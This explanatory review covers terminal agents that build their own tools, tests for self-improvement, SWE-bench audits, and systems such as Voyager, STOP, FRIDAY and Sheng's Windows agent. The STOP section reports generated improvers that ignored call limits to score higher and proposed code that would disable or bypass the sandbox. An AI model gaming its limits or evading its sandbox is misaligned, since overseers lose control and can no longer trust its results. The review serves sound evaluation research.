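# AI agents that start from a terminal and improve themselves by building tools

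## What a terminal agent is, and what would count as improving itself

A terminal agent is a language model that operates a computer by typing commands. A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The terminal, also known as a shell, is a text interface that programmers have used for decades. Someone types a command, the computer runs the program of that name, and the program's output appears as text. Since both the commands and the output are text, a model can take the place of the person at the keyboard. Like that person, it can write new programs as well as run existing ones.

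That ability is the basis for a larger claim, that an agent could start with only a terminal, as the one Sheng described in April 2024 does, write tools that let it do harder tasks, and then use those tools to write better ones. Judging the claim requires knowing what else the agent has when it starts with "only a terminal", and which comparison would show that it had improved.

### The agent loop

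A piece of control code sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, and the model replies with a command. The control code runs the command in the terminal, adds the output to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or reaches a limit. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), for example, stopped every model after 50 turns.

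Suppose the task is to repair a program that crashes on a missing date. The model's first command might be `grep -rn "parse_date" .`, which searches every file in the project for the function that reads dates. The terminal prints one line, `./report.py:41: d = parse_date(row[2])`. This gives the file and line number, so the model's next command is `sed -n '30,50p' report.py`, which prints lines 30 to 50 of that file. Between the two commands, the model's input grew to include the search result, but the model itself did not change.

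By the tenth time the model needs this pair of steps, it may do better to save them in a file named `ctx` and type `ctx parse_date` from then on. The file is now a tool, and the shell runs it the same way it runs `grep`, which came with the operating system. The one practical difference is that the model's tool may not last. Benchmarks usually run each task in a fresh container (a sealed-off copy of a small computer system), and a script the model leaves inside disappears with the container unless the experimenters copy it out.

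### Weights and scaffold

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent as a pair:

A = (θ, Σ)

θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it continues any text. Σ (sigma) stands for the scaffold, everything around the model that makes it an agent. The survey divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as the loop above. The script `ctx` is one of the tools.

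Almost all work on terminal agents changes the scaffold Σ and leaves the model's weights θ alone, so one step of improvement takes (θ, Σₜ) to (θ, Σₜ₊₁). As Ren and colleagues point out, scaffold changes are quicker to make and easier to undo than retraining, though they depend more on the context in which the agent made them. In some systems the scaffold is a folder of source code. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, with a fixed model that proposes edits to the program that runs it.

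Some changes look like self-improvement in this notation but don't count as it. One is a change to the record of the current task. A model that has just read the right file will choose a better next command, but the control code discards the record when the task ends. Another is a change to the code the agent is working on. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) strictly separates the software an agent produces from the agent itself, because an agent can fix a thousand bugs without changing how it approaches the next one.

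It is harder to decide whether a script that the model writes halfway through a task and uses until the end counts as self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues accept reuse within a single task as a form of self-evolution if it improves the work that follows. Ren and colleagues hold that an update to the scaffold should outlast the task. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects which experiments count as evidence, and it is a good reason to test separately for benefits within a task and benefits on later tasks.

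### What the minimal starting point already contains

An agent that starts with only a terminal in practice has a lot of software available. For the containers in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, professional engineers installed the system packages, the build tools and every library that each project depends on, and kept adjusting the setup until the project and its tests ran without further work. The Python tasks come with their own virtual environments, and the JavaScript and TypeScript tasks come with npm or yarn, which are programs that fetch and install ready-made code by name. Where the container also has internet access, one command can install a library that took other people years to write.

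The model contributes more than the container does. It was trained on a great deal of public code and can reproduce some of it from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 probed three other models for memorized details of a well-known set of programming problems. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix a human programmer had written for one problem after receiving a fragment of the problem's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the middle of another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced details of a problem's description and fix, including line numbers, when given only the problem's ID.

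An agent that writes a search tool and adds it to its container may have learned nothing by doing so. Programs for searching code are among the most common things in the text its model was trained on, so the agent may already have been able to do what the tool does.

A tool can help an agent even with tasks it could already do. A person who can find a square root by hand still benefits from a calculator, which is faster and more accurate. Solving problems that were previously out of reach is a different kind of gain, and the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) separates the two when it reviews experiments on scaffolds. A single average score can't distinguish them. If an agent solves a task in two attempts out of ten with only a shell, and in nine out of ten with a tool, the tool has made it more reliable. The case for a new ability is much stronger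 if the agent fails in a hundred attempts with only a shell but succeeds with the tool.

### Five tests

"The agent improves itself" can mean several things, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists them by how much a researcher would have to show, from least to most.

| Test | What the agent does | Comparison that the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Builds a working tool | The tool's output against answers known to be right |
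| 2 | Does better with the tool than with a shell alone | The same model, tasks and budget, with and without self-made tools |
| 3 | Uses one tool to build another | Building the second tool with the first at hand, and again with the first removed |
| 4 | Gets help from its tools on later tasks | New tasks, with the tool library kept and with it wiped |
| 5 | Becomes better at producing improvements | The old and the new improver, each working on the same starting agent with the same resources |

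Test 1 asks little of a model that has read thousands of similar scripts. Most of the difficulty starts with test 2, where the natural mistake is to compare an agent before and after without holding anything else still. Zhou and colleagues define the gain as an average over tasks at a fixed budget:

ΔJ = E[ s(A′, q; B) − s(A, q; B) ]

In this formula, q is a task drawn from those the claim covers, A is the agent without the change, A′ is the agent with it, s is the score, E is the average over tasks and repeated runs, and B is the budget, which is the same for both agents. The budget matters because writing a tool uses turns and money. The shell-only agent could have used the same turns for a second attempt, and second attempts often succeed. The baseline should also be strong, such as mini-SWE-agent. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes the "Bash Only"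 leaderboard, which uses that agent.

Even a tool that the agent calls constantly may contribute nothing. Zhou and colleagues observe that a stored skill can recommend a step the agent would have taken anyway. To check for this, they stop the agent with and without the skill at the same point in a task and measure how much the probabilities of its possible next actions differ. If they don't differ, the tool had no influence at that point. A large difference shows influence, but not whether the tool helped. They also want wins and losses counted separately. If a tool lets an agent solve 12 new tasks in a hundred but makes it fail 9 that it used to solve, the net gain of 3 percentage points hides both changes.

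A second program that calls the first is not enough to pass test 3, because the agent might have written the second just as quickly without the first. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a condition for showing that a system contributed to its own successor: one must vary some part of the system and find that the production of the successor changes. For a terminal agent, this means deleting the first tool and asking for the second again. A large tool library is no evidence either way, since an agent could write fifty scripts independently of each other, and all of them would pass test 1 but none would pass test 3.

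Test 4 needs tasks that had no part in making the tools. Zhou and colleagues ask for three separate sets: one from which the agent builds its updates, one for choosing which updates to keep, and one for the final score. A random split is inadequate because two bugs in the same project can share files and even tests. Splitting by project or date is safer. The control is a frozen copy of the agent that sees the same material and gets the same chances to repair its work but does not keep the update. This control is needed because more experience does not always help. Zhou and colleagues cite CTIM-Rover, an agent that did no better with a memory of earlier tasks than without one, probably because the stored examples distracted it.

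Carrying tools forward also changes the sums on cost. If an update costs C_evolve to produce, the agent uses it N times, and each use costs C_use, then the average cost of a use is

C̄ = C_evolve / N + C_use

In an invented example, a script takes 20,000 tokens to write (a token is a chunk of text, roughly a short word) and 500 tokens each time the agent uses it, while doing the same job by hand takes 1,500. The script saves 1,000 tokens per use, so it makes up for the tokens spent writing it at the twentieth use. An agent will seldom use a script that often within one task but easily could over hundreds of tasks, so it might fail test 2 on token use and still pass test 4.

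Test 5 is the one that "recursive self-improvement" properly refers to, and rising scores do not satisfy it. An agent whose score climbs from 20% to 35% to 50% over successive rounds may be using the same method of improvement each time, and the method may be no better at the end than it was at the start. Nor does a slowing climb show that the method got worse, since the later gains may simply be harder to find. The way out is to compare the methods from a common start. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), which deals with robots, writes P for a procedure that turns one learner into a better one, L₀ for the shared starting learner and J for the score on a common test. A new procedure P′ is an improvement on P if

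J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀))

with the same resources and the same evaluation on both sides. The idea transfers to terminal agents directly: take the agent as it was on the first day, let the old improver and the new improver each work on a fresh copy, and see whose copy ends up better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets a similar bar, with matched budgets and independent tests.

In *From Grind to Grasp*, a successor shows "recursive gain" if it achieves a comparable further improvement with strictly less work than its predecessor needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. The paper uses the term "recursive improvement" only when this holds over multiple generations. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* adds the question of whether the improved improver is also better at improving itself. It includes a control in which experimenters keep the improver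 but withhold the knowledge it collected from earlier repairs. If the gain disappears, it came from that knowledge.

The tests are ordered by how much evidence a positive result would provide for the larger claim, but an agent could pass a later test without passing every earlier one. It could carry useful tools from task to task (test 4) without having used any of them to build another (test 3). It could also, in principle, get better at rewriting its own prompts without having any tools of its own.

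### The benchmarks, and what their scores can bear

Most of the evidence comes from a family of programming benchmarks called SWE-bench. To build the original, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (changes that programmers propose to a shared codebase) from 12 popular Python projects. They selected those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue, and that changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

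The agent gets the issue and the codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, but not the tests, and has to produce a patch. It solves the task only if every associated test passes, including the tests that used to fail and a larger number that check whether the patch broke anything else. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no terminal and had to write its patch from files that a retrieval program chose and pasted into the prompt.

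Verified is a cleaned-up subset. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers to each, and kept 500 whose descriptions and tests seemed fair. Researchers sometimes run slightly fewer; Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, for example, gives results for 484. Many of the 500 need only small changes, including 161 that Deng and colleagues found need just one or two changed lines.

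Deng and colleagues designed SWE-bench Pro to be a harder test. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, and the reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. There are 731 public tasks, 858 kept private as a check on overfitting, and 276 from the private code of start-up companies. In their results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on the public tasks, with 43.6%, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on the companies' code, with 17.8%. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of commercial codebases. Unfamiliarity could also have played a part, since no model is likely to have read the companies' code in training.

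Polyglot, from the makers of the coding assistant Aider, consists of self-contained exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, with no large codebase to search. Researchers often use it to check whether an agent that improved on SWE-bench has become better at programming in general or only at repairing Python projects. For example, Ren, Rong and colleagues let their coding agent rewrite itself without benchmark results to guide it, tested the result on 60 tasks from Pro, and then ran the same agent on Polyglot, where it averaged 69.3%.

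The faults of these benchmarks are well documented, and the best evidence comes from OpenAI, which had been reporting its own scores on them. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems in Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the full 500. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had not asked for. Because of these faults and signs that models had memorised some of the answers, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended Pro.

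OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro after about five months. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated review under human supervision judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by software engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The faults included the familiar over-strict tests and descriptions that leave out what the tests demand, as well as misleading instructions and tests that an incomplete fix could pass.

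Faults of that last kind raise scores, so assuming that every model is a little better than its score would not correct for the problem. Frontier models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

Most of these problems don't invalidate a comparison between two agents. If both use the same model, they start with the same memorised answers, and if both attempt the same tasks, they face the same bad tests. The difference between their scores can therefore be meaningful even when neither score is meaningful on its own. It will tend to be too small, because tasks that neither agent can pass dilute it. If 30% of the tasks are impossible for both, a gain of 10 points on the sound tasks shrinks to 7 points overall. The agents'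 set-ups also have to match. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, documents its hardware because infrastructure may affect the results.

Even a matched comparison can mislead in two ways. The first is specific to agents that change themselves, which may adapt to the quirks of a fixed set of tasks over hundreds of revisions, as Ren, Rong and colleagues warn. If the tests are faulty, the agent may adapt to the faults too. The second is chance, since researchers often run their agents on a small part of a benchmark to save money. Near a score of 70%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points on 500 tasks and about 6 on 60, so a 5-point lead that would deserve attention on 500 tasks could easily be luck on 60.

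## Before 2024: programs that made their own tools

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea of a machine that designs better machines in the mid-1960s. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at design, and could design a machine better than itself. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1966 that once programs could really improve themselves "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". Nobody yet knew how to build the machines Good and Minsky described. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to both men.

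Douglas Lenat tried a small version of self-improvement with EURISKO, a program he began in 1976. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, including some for using and changing the others. In 1981 it designed the fleet that won a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which players build warships within a fixed budget. But it couldn't go beyond the knowledge Lenat had given it, and he had to write out that knowledge by hand for each new subject. His frustration with this work led him to start Cyc, a project to build a general store of knowledge first.

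*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that built up a library of reusable functions. While "awake", it searched for programs that solved a set of tasks. In one kind of "sleep", it turned patterns common to those programs into new functions. In another, it trained a neural network to guess which functions a new task would need. It judged new functions by how much they compressed the programs. Suppose ten programs all contain the same sequence of 20 symbols. Writing it out each time takes 200 symbols, but defining it once and calling it by a one-symbol name takes 30. A function that shortens many solutions is useful in many places, and it also shortens the search for the next solution. DreamCoder worked in eight domains, but in each it started from a small programming language and a set of tasks that people had prepared.

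Large language models gave such programs a new starting point, because the models had already been trained on a lot of code and general knowledge. In 2023 and early 2024, four projects used these models to make tools or to improve the code around the models.

### Voyager: a library of skills in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game with no set goal, in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. Some tools depend on others, since a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron and an iron one to mine diamonds. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play the game by writing JavaScript programs. The model's weights stayed fixed, so the agent could improve only by keeping the programs it had written.

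The agent chose its own tasks through what Wang and colleagues call an automatic curriculum. The control code prompted GPT-4 for one new task that was interesting but not too hard, giving it the player's position, surroundings and belongings, and lists of the tasks completed and failed so far. People shaped these choices more than the word "automatic" suggests, since their prompt ruled out building, placing, planting and trading because the agent couldn't see the screen and so couldn't easily check the results. *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later account of the system, notes that the prompt also steers the agent towards collecting resources, from wood up to diamond.

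For each task, GPT-4 wrote a function, and the control code ran it in the game. The next prompt included any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a message that the player needed two more planks. A separate call to GPT-4 compared the player's state with the task to judge whether the program had succeeded, and suggested a correction if it hadn't. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task. The checking step sometimes made mistakes, such as not accepting spider string as evidence that the player had killed a spider.

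A program that passed the check went into the skill library. GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of it, and the control code stored the program under an embedding of that description (a list of numbers, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists). For each new task, the control code added the five closest programs to the prompt for GPT-4 to call or adapt. One stored skill, `craftWoodenPlanks`, calls the function `mineWoodLog`, which Wang and colleagues did not supply, so the agent presumably wrote it earlier.

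The agent started with eight ready-made functions, though, for tasks such as mining a block, crafting an item or killing a creature. It also had Mineflayer, an existing code library that finds paths and moves the player along them. Many of the agent's skills are just a few calls to these functions, with checks that it has the right materials. After each death, the game revived the player with all its belongings.

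Voyager found 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, 3.3 times as many as the other agents Wang and colleagues tried. It also made wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, a popular agent program that they adapted to Minecraft. AutoGPT needed 92 iterations on average and Voyager needed 6, but Voyager without its library needed only 7, so the library contributed almost nothing to that speedup. The library seems to have mattered more for more advanced tools. Iron tools took 21 iterations with it and 29 without, and only the version with the library made a diamond tool, in one run out of three.

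A second experiment gives better evidence. Wang and colleagues started the player with no belongings in a new world and gave the agent four tasks it had not seen before, with a limit of 50 iterations each.

| Task | Iterations with the library (successes) | Iterations without it (successes) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| Golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
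| Lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
| Compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

This nearly meets test 4, since the tasks are new and the only difference is whether the agent has its library. The library saved time on all four tasks but did little to extend what the agent could do, since the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. Voyager's library extended AutoGPT's abilities more, raising its successes from 0 to 4 out of 12 attempts. These counts exclude the iterations used to build the library. The library saved an average of about 11 iterations per task, so it would take about 15 similar tasks to make up for an exploration run of 160 iterations.

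Other parts of the system mattered at least as much as the library. When Wang and colleagues replaced the curriculum with a random one, the agent found 93% fewer items. Removing the checking step cut the number by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, the agent found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. Without the library, progress levelled off later in the run, when one would expect stored skills to help most.

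### One model makes the tool, another uses it

Voyager used an expensive model to write every program. *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) split the work between two models. GPT-4 wrote a tool once for each type of problem, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, used it from then on.

The tool maker started with three solved examples of a problem and wrote a general Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, the tool maker received the error and tried again. It then turned three more examples into tests. If a test failed, the tool maker could correct how the test called the function, but not the function itself. Finally, it packaged the function with the tests, which showed the cheaper model how to turn a question in English into a function call.

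Cai and colleagues ran this on six types of problem, with 240 test questions for each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Problem type | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
| Tracking objects as they change places | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Closing brackets in the right order | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
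| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Chinese remainder theorem | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9 | 100 | 55.6 | 100 |

The gains are large, but the comparison favors the tools because the models working alone had to answer in words, without running any code. A model that sorts words by writing them out will make mistakes that a computer's sorting function does not. So the table mostly shows the benefit of running a program. It can't show whether a saved program is better than a new one written for each question, which is the comparison that matters for an agent with a terminal.

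Cost is a stronger reason to save the program. If a call to GPT-4 costs C and a call to GPT-3.5 costs c, answering n questions costs about nC with GPT-4 alone, but about nc + C if GPT-4 makes a tool once and GPT-3.5 uses it. If C is 15c, 240 questions cost 3,600c with GPT-4 alone and 255c with the tool. The second figure assumes that GPT-4 makes the tool in one call, but even with ten calls the total would be only 390c.

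GPT-3.5 could use the tools but often couldn't make them. It failed in all five attempts to make a working tool for each of the ordering, tracking and meeting problems, usually because its function fitted only the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in three or four of five attempts on the same problems. Both models succeeded every time on the other three types, so whether the tool maker needs to be a strong model depends on how hard the tool is to write.

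People had sorted the problems into types and supplied the six solved examples for each. Cai and colleagues also tested a third model, the dispatcher, that could take over some of the sorting. It picked the right existing tool for about 95% of questions and was about 96% accurate in deciding whether a question needed a new one. If no tool fitted, they planned to have a strong model or a human answer until there were enough examples to make one. The tools didn't build on one another, and they left having the tool maker upgrade old tools for new problems to future work, so the system can't show the compounding that test 3 checks for.

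### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman and colleagues took up the harder question of whether a program that improves other programs can improve itself. Their system, the Self-Taught Optimizer or STOP, starts with an "improver" that people wrote. The improver takes a scoring function u, an existing solution s and a language model L, and returns a solution that should score higher:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

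The first version, which they call the seed improver, is short. It asks the model for several improved versions of the solution, scores them, and returns the best one. To decide whether one improver is better than another, Zelikman and colleagues give each improver a score of its own. They call it the meta-utility, and it is the average quality of the solutions that the improver produces over a set of tasks D:

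û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ u(I(u, s, L))

The sum runs over every pair of scoring function and starting solution in D. Since an improver is itself a piece of code with a score, it can serve as the solution for an improver to work on. STOP therefore gives the current improver its own code to improve:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

The main experiment used a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and some of the labels are wrong. The task is to predict the labels of new strings. Zelikman and colleagues chose it because it is hard, quick to score and less well known than most puzzles, so the model was less likely to have seen a solution.

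The average score on puzzles held back from the improvement process rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4 but fell with GPT-3.5. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs (12%) gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5's ideas were often sensible but badly coded. Some of its changes did no harm to a short puzzle solution but broke the improver, which is longer. Scores also fell with Mixtral, an openly available model, but more slowly, because most of its changes were small, such as better documentation. The seed improver had scored slightly higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), so being good at the original task was not enough to make a model good at rewriting the improver.

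GPT-4's improvers used search methods familiar to programmers. Some kept a list of the best solutions so far and worked on several at once. Others combined parts of different solutions, as evolutionary algorithms do, or made riskier changes early and safer ones later. GPT-4's training data ended before researchers had published some of these methods as ways to organise calls to a language model.

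Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round, and tried it on five tasks it had not been used on before. It beat the seed improver on all of them. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a task about assigning facilities to locations. This resembles test 5 because the old and new improvers worked from the same starting solutions, though it is less clear that they used the same resources. The seed improver requests candidates from the model and stops, whereas a later improver printed in the paper calls the model repeatedly and counts down its remaining calls. Some of the gain may come from using more of the allowed calls.

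STOP also measures self-improvement only indirectly. Its meta-utility scores an improver on how well it solves tasks, on the assumption that a better solver will also be better at rewriting improvers. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and that individual runs sometimes got worse from one round to the next. They don't claim full recursive self-improvement, because the language model never changes. In 2026, researchers returned to improvers that can edit themselves, with closer controls.

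People supplied the seed improver, the scoring functions, the starting solutions and the limits on how many calls a program could make. In early trials, programs that ignored the limits scored better, so the improver selected them. Another program returned its answers in an unexpected format, and a faulty scoring function gave it an accuracy of over 1,000%. In a separate check of 10,000 proposed improvements, 0.42% of GPT-4's contained code that would have disabled or bypassed the sandbox, the restricted area where the programs were supposed to run. A warning in the prompt did not lower this rate.

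### FRIDAY: tools on a real computer

Voyager's tools worked only inside a game, and STOP's worked on small puzzles. *OS-Copilot* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2024) moved tool-making to ordinary computers. It introduced a framework for agents on Linux and macOS. FRIDAY, the agent built with that framework, could run Python and bash, call online services, and control the mouse and keyboard.

A planner splits the user's request into smaller jobs. For each job, FRIDAY searches its stored tools for one that fits. If nothing is close enough, the model writes a new one. In Wu and colleagues' example, the job is to switch a Mac to dark mode, and the model writes a small Python class that does it through AppleScript, Apple's language for controlling programs. FRIDAY saves the class to a file and runs it from the terminal. The model then judges whether the job is done. If it is, the model rates how useful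 the tool is likely to be again, from 0 to 10, and FRIDAY keeps only tools that score above 8. If the job has failed, FRIDAY gets up to three attempts to repair the tool or the plan.

FRIDAY had more than a terminal. People had written its planner, memory, checking step and four starting tools for basic functions such as web browsing and turning speech into text.

Wu and colleagues tested FRIDAY on GAIA, 466 questions that require things like searching the web, reading files and doing calculations. FRIDAY first made nine more tools while working through a practice set. It then answered 40.86% of questions correctly on the easiest level of the test, compared with 30.3% for the best earlier system, GPT-4 with plugins that people had picked for each question. Without the practice stage, FRIDAY still scored 36.56%, so most of its lead came from the parts that people had designed. The practice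 added 4.3 percentage points, which is four more correct answers out of 93 questions, and a difference of that size could easily be luck. It added 2.5 points on the middle level and nothing on the hardest.

A second test showed a far bigger effect. FRIDAY at first solved none of 20 spreadsheet tasks. It then set itself ten practice tasks in Excel, made eight tools while solving them, and solved 12 of the 20 test tasks. SheetCopilot, an agent with spreadsheet operations that people had written and checked by hand, solved 11 with the same model.

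The tools may account for less of the jump from 0% to 60% than it seems. Before practice, FRIDAY failed because it kept trying to handle spreadsheets with pandas and matplotlib, Python packages for analysing data and drawing charts. The practice tasks were about using openpyxl, a package made for editing Excel files, so FRIDAY may only have needed to know which package to use. Wu and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which would be to name the right package in the prompt and give the agent no tools.

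### Were the stored tools actually reused?

Voyager, the tool makers and FRIDAY all assume that the programs they store will be useful again. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, checked that assumption in two other systems that solve mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and stores lemmas, small proven statements that might help with later proofs. TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs, and stores helper functions. The developers of both systems had designed them for reuse and reported higher accuracy.

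Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted lemma reuse directly, treating a lemma as reused only if it appeared in a second solution. They looked first for exact copies, then for any later solution that used the same name, in case the model had adapted the lemma.

LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. In the published logs, which cover the final attempt at each problem it solved, only 1,233 of them appeared in the model's prompts. It reused one lemma verbatim, once. Counting matches by name raises the number of reused lemmas to six, each reused once. TroVE ended up with 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, two of them, one that tests for prime numbers and one that tests for perfect squares, were reused a total of three times in correct solutions.

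If reuse was that rare, something else must have raised the scores. TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and takes the most common answer. Normally, five of the 15 draw on the library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues turned that option off but kept the total at 15 to keep the voting the same. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested, and two of the increases were statistically significant. In number theory, for example, it rose from 25.8% to 29.0%. An earlier comparison by TroVE's developers had also removed the programs written without the library, so it couldn't separate the effect of reuse from that of varied attempts.

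Researchers tested LEGO-Prover by giving each problem its own store, so that problems could not share lemmas. This version solved one problem fewer than the original. The researchers suspect that the system's benefit comes from breaking a problem into steps and retrying the ones that fail. However, the experiment covered only 12 problems and two runs, which gave a shared library little opportunity to help. Lemmas could also have helped indirectly, as examples for the model to imitate.

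Berlot-Attwell and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out such systems learning reusable tools. The mathematics questions may have had too little in common, and Python's standard libraries may already have covered what they did share. Minecraft tasks have more in common, since almost every advanced item needs wood, stone or iron, which an agent has to gather repeatedly. Voyager's own test also removed only the library, which makes its result harder to attribute to other parts of the agent. The criticism applies more directly to FRIDAY's results on GAIA, where the questions vary widely and the gain was small.

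The same three researchers returned to LEGO-Prover in *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), where they argue that the field has serious misconceptions about how well these methods work. They call on researchers to examine how a system uses its library, as some did for terminal agents in 2026, and to give the version without a library the same amount of computation.

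## April 2024: an agent given only a terminal

FRIDAY, the agent that Wu and colleagues built, still depended on much ready-made code. In *From Language Models to Practical Self-Improving Computer Agents* (2024), Alex Sheng of New York University tried to use almost no such code. He connected GPT-4 to the command line of a Windows computer, told the model how the control code would handle its replies, and invited it to write tools for itself. He argues that such an agent can write software that extends its abilities, use that software on harder tasks, and potentially build more sophisticated tools with it. He calls this a recursively self-improving agent.

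Sheng's evidence is three demonstrations in which a user, apparently Sheng himself, gives the agent tasks in conversation. The transcripts are short enough to follow step by step, and they usually show which ideas came from the agent and which from the user.

### The loop

The control code starts with a set of instructions for the model, adds the user's task, and then repeats these steps:

1. It sends the prompt to the model and receives a reply.
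2. If the reply contains a block of Python code, it saves the block in a file called `python_1.txt`, overwriting whatever was there.
3. If the reply contains a block of terminal commands, it runs them one line at a time and collects the output.
4. It sends the output back to the model, and the cycle begins again.
5. If the reply contains neither code nor commands, it stops and waits for the user.

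Sheng's general description allows for a limit on the number of steps, but he set none in the demonstrations.

The control code saves the Python before it runs any commands, so a command can use a program from the same reply. To make a file viewer, for example, the model writes the program in a Python block and puts two commands below it. The first, `copy python_1.txt viewfile.py`, copies the program to a permanent file, and the second, `python viewfile.py sample.txt`, runs it.

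The fixed file saves the agent from typing programs into the Windows command line, where a fifty-line program has to be added to a file one line at a time and a misplaced quotation mark can spoil the result. But it also means Sheng gave the agent slightly more than a terminal, since it had a separate way to write programs to disk. The control code keeps only the first Python block in each reply, so the agent can save one program per turn and has to copy it elsewhere before writing the next.

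No part of the loop is designed specifically for improvement. It has no score, no separate step for judging whether a task succeeded, and no catalogue of tools, each of which Voyager or FRIDAY had in some form. A tool survives because it is a file on disk, and it makes a difference only if the model later calls it. The model also receives the earlier conversation, which helps it keep track of what it has made. Sheng's pseudocode doesn't show this, but he describes resetting the message history between the first and second demonstrations.

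### What Sheng told the model

The model was gpt-4-1106-preview, a version of GPT-4. In the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), Sheng told it that the computer ran Windows 11 with Python installed, and that the model could read and write only text, so it couldn't use an ordinary text editor. Sheng also told it to assume it would get no outside help.

Several other rules look like responses to mistakes in earlier trials, though Sheng doesn't say so. He told the model not to write Python files line by line from the command line, not to join commands with `&&` (which some versions of the shell reject), and not to leave placeholder comments in place of code. He warned it that a command with no output may still have worked. He also told it never to write a command as an example, because the control code would run it.

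Sheng then announced "the really cool part" and told the model that it could now build its own tools by writing programs and keeping them for later use. He hinted that it could copy `python_1.txt` into a Python file, write programs that accept arguments, and have those programs read `python_1.txt`, so that a tool could work on code the model had just written.

The idea of making tools therefore came from Sheng. His demonstrations can show that GPT-4 is able to act on such an invitation, but not whether a model with a terminal would start making tools unprompted. Sheng reports that prompt wording had an important effect on how well the agent did, but he doesn't compare different prompts.

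The computer also had software that the prompt doesn't mention. An error message in the third demonstration shows that the agent's Python installation already had `requests`, a popular package for fetching web pages. Two of the agent's tools relied on other packages, and the transcripts never show the agent installing them.

### A file viewer and an editor

In the first demonstration, the user asked for a tool that would open a file and show either all of it or a chosen range of lines. The agent wrote `viewfile.py` and tried it on a six-line poem the user had provided, and the tool displayed the whole poem. The agent then explained how the user could view just the first two lines and included the command. Although the agent was apparently only giving advice, the control code runs every command it finds, so it ran this one too. The tool displayed the two lines, so this run also tested its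 line-range option.

The user then asked for an editor and specified most of its design. It needed four functions: replacing a range of lines, deleting a range, replacing a whole file and deleting a file's contents. It should take new text from `python_1.txt` unless the agent named another file, and print instructions when run without arguments. The user also warned about line breaks at the end of a replaced passage. GPT-4 turned this specification into a working program.

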